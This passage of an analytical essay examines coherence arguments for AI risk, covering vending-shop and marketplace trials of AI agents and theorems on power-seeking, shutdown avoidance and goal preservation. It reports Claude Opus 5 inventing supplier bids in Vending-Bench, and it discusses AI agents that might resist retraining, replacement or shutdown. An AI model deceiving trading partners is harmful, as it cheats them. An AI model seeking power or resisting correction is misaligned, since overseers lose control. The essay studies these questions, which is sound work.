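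To find tougher customers, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the shop. One agent ran a vending kiosk in the newsroom and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, the shop started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included several bottles of wine. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) adds that the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory. The agent didn't need to have circular preferences for this to work. As Bales would expect, someone who wants to exploit an agent can usually find an easier way than a money pump.

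#### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, pays a daily fee and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechFeed reports that each model starts with $500 and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with an average of $11,181.87.

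Only the final balance counts, so a dollar adds the same amount to the score wherever it comes from, and a potential in dollars makes sense. However, the score doesn't measure consistency. A model that stocked the wrong drinks at consistent prices could finish behind one that often contradicted itself but stocked what customers like. To measure consistency, a researcher could look for loops in the record of offers that each model accepted and refused, as Echenique and colleagues did with grocery receipts.

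TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model reached its record while making up supplier bids. A supplier that lowers its price because of an invented rival bid loses money, but its preferences may still be consistent, because the loss comes from believing a lie.

### Agents that trade with each other

In a competitive version of the simulation, several models run machines in the same place and can write to each other, trade and send money. They know that their rivals are AI systems but not which ones. TechFeed reports that in a round on July 24, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5, which had done best alone, with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. In principle, money pumps should appear in this version, since agents can easily search for each other's weaknesses. But a single round isn't enough to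 tell whether any did.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then spent a week bargaining on their behalf without consulting them. In the market whose results the employees had agreed to honor, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time for comparison. In two of the four markets, some people's agents were based on Claude Opus 4.5 and others' on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

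Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sellers received an average of $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid an average of $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. The same person's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

These price differences don't necessarily show inconsistency. The buyer had said he would pay up to $100 for a bicycle. If the owner would have accepted $30, any price between $30 and $100 fits fixed valuations on both sides and only determines how they split a gain of $70. Haiku got its owner a smaller share of the gain, but the deal wasted nothing. An inconsistency would show up in what an agent is willing to accept, and a single agreed price only puts a limit on that.

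One deal came closer to the kind of mistake the theorems describe. An agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste well, but not how much a second snowboard would be worth to him. The price it was willing to pay should have depended on what he already owned, just as someone who has several apples would pay less for another.

The employees barely noticed how well their agents had done. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did. Customers who don't notice their losses have little reason to demand a better agent. Anthropic detected these losses only because it ran the same market four times and compared the prices.

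## What efficient use of resources implies about power, goal scope and time horizon

Much of the interest in consistent prices comes from an argument about danger. As Grace (2021) reconstructs the older form, an agent does best by putting consistent numerical values on whatever it cares about and maximizing. Advanced AI systems will therefore be goal-directed, meaning that they will consistently do whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. With the premise about resources added, the argument runs as follows:

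- Capable AI systems waste little of the resources they use.
- A system that wastes little acts on consistent prices.
- A system that acts on consistent prices pursues goals.
- A system that pursues goals gathers resources and resists interference, since both help with almost any goal.

The claim that AI systems will waste little is well supported for the resources that developers watch. In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth argued, without relying on a theorem, that people will design and train AI systems to use money or compute efficiently because they care about those resources and can easily measure how much a system uses. But these resources belong to the developers. A purchasing agent may have learned never to overpay even though it doesn't want money for anything.

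An agent that wastes little will have approximately consistent prices if it makes many small, independent decisions and cares only about totals. This inference can fail when the decisions can't be split into small ones, or when the agent keeps a price gap and looks ahead.

Yudkowsky argues that consistent trades can lead to something like purpose even if the system has no goal written down anywhere. In a passage that *Agency and Coherence* quotes, he imagines training that removes a habit of trading five apples for two oranges on Monday and two oranges for four apples on Tuesday. Each such correction makes the small parts of a system agree a little better with one another. He compares this to a long calculation, in which many separate steps lead to a true statement about numbers although nothing in the person's head checks each step against all the numbers. In his view, a trained system is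 powerful because its parts agree in this way.

*Agency and Coherence* adds that selection could do the same for creatures with random reflexes, because those that never undo their own work reach more situations, some of which help them reproduce. This plausibly explains how a system could come to steer reliably towards something without anybody intending it. It doesn't settle how much power the system would seek, which parts of the world its goals would cover or how far ahead it would plan, and the danger depends on all three.

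### Spending a budget well and wanting a larger one

Robert, the hospital administrator, wastes nothing. He saves 50 lives by dividing $5 million between his two wards, and another million would save about five more. We can't infer from this shadow price whether he can get more money or what he would have to do to get it. If the hospital's board sets the budget and takes no requests, he spends his $5 million and doesn't seek more.

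Now suppose Robert can hold a fundraising dinner that costs $100,000 and brings in $1 million. He would have $5.9 million to spend and save about 54 lives, so he holds the dinner. A donor then offers him another million if he falsifies the hospital's infection figures. The money would save about four more lives, but Robert refuses if he minds the fraud more than he values saving them. His prices for medical care are consistent whether or not he accepts. The shadow price leads him to seek money only if he has a way to get it that doesn't conflict with something he values more.

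Even then, he may stop raising money. Suppose that raising each further million takes staff time that would have saved one life. With these two wards, the shadow price falls to one life per million dollars when the budget reaches $125 million, and he stops there. If a third ward could save five more lives with every extra million, without limit, he would go on raising money for as long as people gave it. Robert is efficient in both cases, but how much he raises depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful for his goal.

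In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a related criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who inferred from instrumental convergence that many intelligent agents would probably pursue things such as resources, survival and better minds. Gallow replies that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He also imagines an AI system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would delay the delivery.

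How much power an agent would seek is a further question. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, but very few would pursue permanent control over everyone else. The risk argument requires AI systems to be willing to disempower humanity to achieve their goals, and a small flaw in those goals wouldn't make them willing. Thorstad's example of a small flaw is valuing people drinking green tea slightly too much.

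He doubts that developers will build systems with much worse flaws by accident. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but weaker evidence of how a more powerful system would act. Zhou and Ackerman found that what models say they prefer does not always affect how hard they work for it.

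### Goals about outcomes and goals about histories

Even if nobody knows what an agent wants, one can ask what most possible goals would lead it to do. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain kind of model, most goals favor keeping options open. Power in this work means the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, as defined in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

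Suppose an agent steers a cart by pressing left or right three times. If it presses left first, the cart rolls into a ditch and the other two presses do nothing. If it presses right first, the cart reaches a junction, and the other two presses take it to one of four barns. A goal assigns a number to each of the five places where the cart can end up, and there are 120 ways to assign five different numbers to them. In 96 of these, a barn has the highest number, so the agent presses right first. In the other 24, the ditch has the highest number, so the agent presses left first.

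The theorems generalize this count. As Thorstad explains them, they compare two choices, one of which leads to a wider set of possible futures. The wider set must contain a copy of the narrower one, with some states relabeled, and the agent must have no other way into either set. Then, whatever numbers a goal uses, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favor the wider choice as favor the narrower one, no matter how steeply the agent discounts later rewards. If the ditch stands for being switched off, most goals in this sense give the agent a reason to avoid it.

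Turner connected this result to coherence. If an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they correspond to a utility function, and swapping two places in the preferences swaps their utilities. So 96 of the 120 relabelings of a consistent set of preferences also favor the junction. If we know only that an agent has consistent preferences about where the cart ends up, Turner regards this as some evidence that the agent will keep its options open.

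We lose this evidence if the agent may care about its whole history of actions and observations, including presses that did nothing. Three presses can form eight sequences, four of which start with left. If we assign a number to each sequence at random, the best sequence is as likely to start with left as with right. So we have no reason to expect an agent to avoid the ditch just because it is consistent over complete histories.

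Goal scope is the part of the world that an agent's utility function depends on. The resource premise restricts it only slightly, requiring that the agent want more money and not care how it spends the money. Robert can meet that requirement and still care how he got the money. Likewise, an agent could use energy with perfect efficiency and firmly prefer to obey its operators without making inconsistent trades.

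#### What the count leaves out

Thorstad objects that such counts depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the agent can choose among a hundred spots to park in the ditch. There are now 104 possible places, and a random goal has a 96% chance of favoring the ditch. Thorstad's own version replaces the off switch with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does nothing harmful. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go to Dreamland and stay there, so developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about it. A possible reply, that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, assumes something about what the agent values, which the count was supposed to avoid.

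Thorstad also denies that the relabelings describe what could easily have happened. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would be a robber, but it isn't mere luck that he is not one. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, far more relabelings would favor crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He expects something similar of an AI system that can learn moral values and has reasonably good training data.

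This second objection is persuasive up to a point. Counting possible goals is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals. Developers know a good deal about that, though not enough to be sure of the result. Whether training reliably produces the values they want is an empirical question that neither the theorem nor the example of the old lady settles.

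Thorstad adds that the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but gave little argument for it. An agent that wanted to save whales would also want power in their sense, because it would want to be able to save more whales.

### How often random goals favor power

Gallow examines the same question with ordinary decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices would be rational for it. Given any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more, it is more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. An option with a single sure result may be what the agent wants most or least. The value of a gamble is an average of several results, so it is rarely extreme,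 and the gamble is less often the agent's first choice. In Gallow's example with three options, the agent's chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%, rather than a third each.

This bias toward leaving less to chance doesn't favor the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks an agent that improves its own mind probably leaves more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

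The even odds between two options are consistent with the example of the cart. A random goal is as likely to prefer the ditch to the nearest barn as the other way round, but the agent still usually presses right first, because that press keeps four barns available and the other leaves only the ditch. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, and another towards keeping one's present desires. He finds none towards survival, resources or technology as such, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that his assumptions about rationality were standard, and that objections should address how he spread probabilities over the agent's desires. He asked anyone who objected to name a better distribution.

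Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the original idea contains some truth that Gallow and Thorstad miss. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals that must choose between them is more likely than not to choose the larger one. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, practically every goal favors the larger position, and the agent will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

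Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute may extend an agent's options in this way, though he says this involves quite a bit of idealization. He doesn't count relabelings in this argument, so Dreamland is no objection to it. But a real choice rarely adds options without removing any. For example, Robert spends an evening as well as $100,000 on his dinner.

When two positions each offer something the other lacks, we may be unable to say which gives more power. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome is sure to succeed in the first position and has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance in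 the first and a 1/2 chance in the second. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger when they could gain more of it. An agent with nearly any goal would have reason to want the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal. If future AI agents instead live among many rivals, as people do now, even the most powerful can't hope for anything like this ability, and seeking power often means giving up a quiet life. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence might then be of little use for predicting what they will do.

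The danger to people also depends on the agent's attitude to power and on whether its power reduces theirs. An agent might simply be averse to seeking power, as Robert is to fraud, but Tarsney thinks that someone who knows nothing about the agent should consider an attraction to power just as likely. One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, and who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever any of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

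Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and he is skeptical of the argument that optimization removes agents that don't. His results therefore can't support the earlier steps from low waste to maximization.

#### Resisting interference

Suppose Robert's board decides to replace him. If his successor would spend the money just as well, he has no reason to resist on his patients' account, because no lives depend on who has the job. He does have a reason if the successor plans to spend it on a marble lobby, and he will act on it if he can do so without conflicting with anything he values more. Again, we can't tell any of this from how well he divides the budget between the wards.

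Changing an agent's goals is a harder case, because the successor is then the agent itself. Gallow finds that random desires favor their own preservation. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the usual explanation and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an efficient agent can let its developers retrain it without making a mistake.

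### Why the distance of the goal matters

An agent's time horizon is how far in the future its intended outcomes lie. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows how a long horizon can make consistency meaningful even without a resource. In the paper's toy world, the agent cares only about the final state, so a policy of always staying put can be best only if all final states are equally good.

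The proof gives a value to every earlier state by the rule that governed the number player's table of best scores. If V(S, t) is the value of state S at time t, the rule is:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.

A commenter on the theorem gave the example of a building with a front door and a side door, where a visitor can reach prize room A or prize room B from either door. She goes to A when she enters at the front and to B when she enters at the side. Since she turns down each room for the other, her policy can be optimal only if the two rooms have equal value.

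Now suppose the visit continues past the rooms, and she always goes from room A to the garden and from room B to the street. Each room is worth as much as the place it leads to, so the garden and the street must also have equal value. Every reversal, however early, therefore implies that two final states have equal value.

If these equations don't link all the final states, the states fall into groups, with equal values inside each group. The policy's choices between groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle would give another equation and merge the groups. We can therefore number the groups from least to most preferred, and the policy is optimal for a goal that uses those numbers as values.

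The result still holds approximately if the visitor makes small mistakes. If her policy always gets within $5 of the best she could have done, the garden and the street can differ in value by at most $5.

#### When the theorem has no content

Suppose the visitor walks straight ahead both when she goes to A from the front door and when she goes to B from the side door, and she enjoys this enough to value it at 3. Her policy is now optimal even if A is worth 2 more than B. With large enough rewards of this kind at every step, any policy would be optimal. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with electric fields. We can produce any field by placing charges wherever we like, but only certain fields are possible in empty space. Their theorem is informative about stretches of time in which nothing happens that the agent cares about directly.

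Including a record of the past in each state has the same effect as rewards along the way. If "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" count as different states, the visitor never faces the same choice twice, so she can't reverse herself. Another participant noted that the theorem also doesn't constrain an agent that always starts in the same place and has only one route to each ending, because whatever it does is the best way of getting to where it ended up. Goals about complete histories have the same problem.

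One could object that everything an agent does leaves some physical trace, so a resolution never to use one's little finger could in principle be restated as an enormously complicated preference about the air molecules on January 1, 2050. The same participant considered this technicality irrelevant, because many different histories lead to outcomes that no one can tell apart by measurement. Someone who cares only about what a ledger shows on that date can do as they please for 25 years and then hack into it. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, a preference about its contents would really be a preference about the whole 25 years.

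Wentworth agreed that the technical point was correct and added that the theorem assumes an agent that sees the entire state of the world, which no real agent does. The theorem can easily allow some randomness in what happens next, but the proof fails if the agent is unsure of its present state, because earlier states no longer have values that the agent can act on. Such an agent may also want to leave notes for itself in the world, which can look like inconsistent behavior. A full theorem would have to derive the agent's probabilities as well as its values.

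### From resources to distant outcomes

Wentworth's work on the theorem reflects a change in his view. A commenter had described the usual reply to Shah's objection, that the frightening systems are those that maximize utility over resources people care about. The commenter accepted this reply but asked why a superintelligence would be such a system.

Wentworth recognized the reply about resources as his own earlier position. He still thought it was correct, but over the previous year or so he had moved to a different one. He would now say that any utility function that fits an ordinary system usually concerns only details close to the system in space and time. He would add that to steer distant parts of the world, for example by making and carrying out long-term plans, a system must behave approximately as if it maximized a utility function over those distant things.

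The commenter agreed that long-term planners are much more frightening, but still saw a large difference between using a resource well and maximizing it. Training an AI system to be useful will certainly give it preferences about the resources people care about. But an agent can rank states of the world in many ways that broadly favor having those resources without pushing for as much of them as possible. Robert, for example, uses every dollar well but values dollars only for what they do for his patients.

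Wentworth answered that the new version doesn't mention resources and requires only a notion of space and time. The commenter replied that someone still has to decide which features of the distant future count, because otherwise every system is optimizing something at a distance.

Each of them has a point. The new version avoids assuming that the agent wants money, and it explains why a theorem about consistency can constrain a long-term planner but not a robot that twitches. But it assumes a system that steers distant outcomes, which the risk argument was supposed to establish. Wentworth partly acknowledged this, saying that he uses utility maximization mainly because it makes various problems easy to illustrate, and that he expects most of those problems to remain without it. Another participant proposed dropping the theorems and saying that systems with preferences about the distant future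 are frightening, so that the discussion could turn to whether people are likely to build them.

### Efficiency within one task and across tasks

Suppose an AI agent translates documents, and its operator allows it 10 hours of compute for each of two jobs. The quality of the first translation is 10√x if the agent works on it for x hours, and that of the second is 20√y if it works on it for y hours. The agent uses each allowance as well as it can and gets a total quality of about 95. At 10 hours, extra compute would add quality at a rate of about 1.6 per hour on the first job and 3.2 per hour on the second. The agent could therefore have done better across the two jobs with the same 20 hours, since 4 hours on the first and 16 on the second would have given a total of 100.

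The agent has wasted nothing, because it wasn't allowed to move hours between the jobs. Its shadow price for an hour is consistent within each job but can differ between them. If it planned across jobs, it would have a reason to finish the first in few hours, to ask whether unused hours carry over, and to make sure it was still running when the second arrived. These are mild forms of gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. They come from the longer horizon, since the agent is just as careful with its hours when it takes one job at a time.

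Turner has suggested something similar about people and other agents with many separate concerns. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* quotes his remark that utility is a useful measuring stick in some situations. Someone who likes both dogs and diamonds can use it to plan sensibly, without wasting resources that could have brought more of either. It doesn't follow that the person has one utility function for dogs and diamonds in every situation. A reader added that agents will probably remove the contradictions they notice in what they care about at the time, but they won't want to become maximizers in all respects, because that would mean changing themselves in ways that conflict with their present preferences.

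Another reader pointed out that a language model trained only to predict text may be highly consistent in the sense that what it does in one context doesn't undermine what it does in another. But the utility function that describes it concerns only its next output, so the model could predict text very efficiently without aiming at anything that happens later.

Consistency does matter more in long tasks. In a comment on *Agency and Coherence*, a reader compared a perfectly consistent agent with a slightly faster one that makes an inconsistent move in 1% of its steps. If a single such move ruins the plan, the faster agent has a better than even chance of completing 68 steps but less than a 1% chance of completing 500. A developer who wants a system to complete very long plans therefore has a reason, which the translation agent's developer lacks, to make it consistent across the whole plan.

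The developer could also limit the harm by having the agent's plan end when its task does. But an agent that works on one task at a time can still help create one that doesn't. In the discussion of *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, one participant argued that agents with loose and changeable values may decline to become single-minded maximizers but still build one. The participant noted that humans have such values and are already building AI systems of novel designs.
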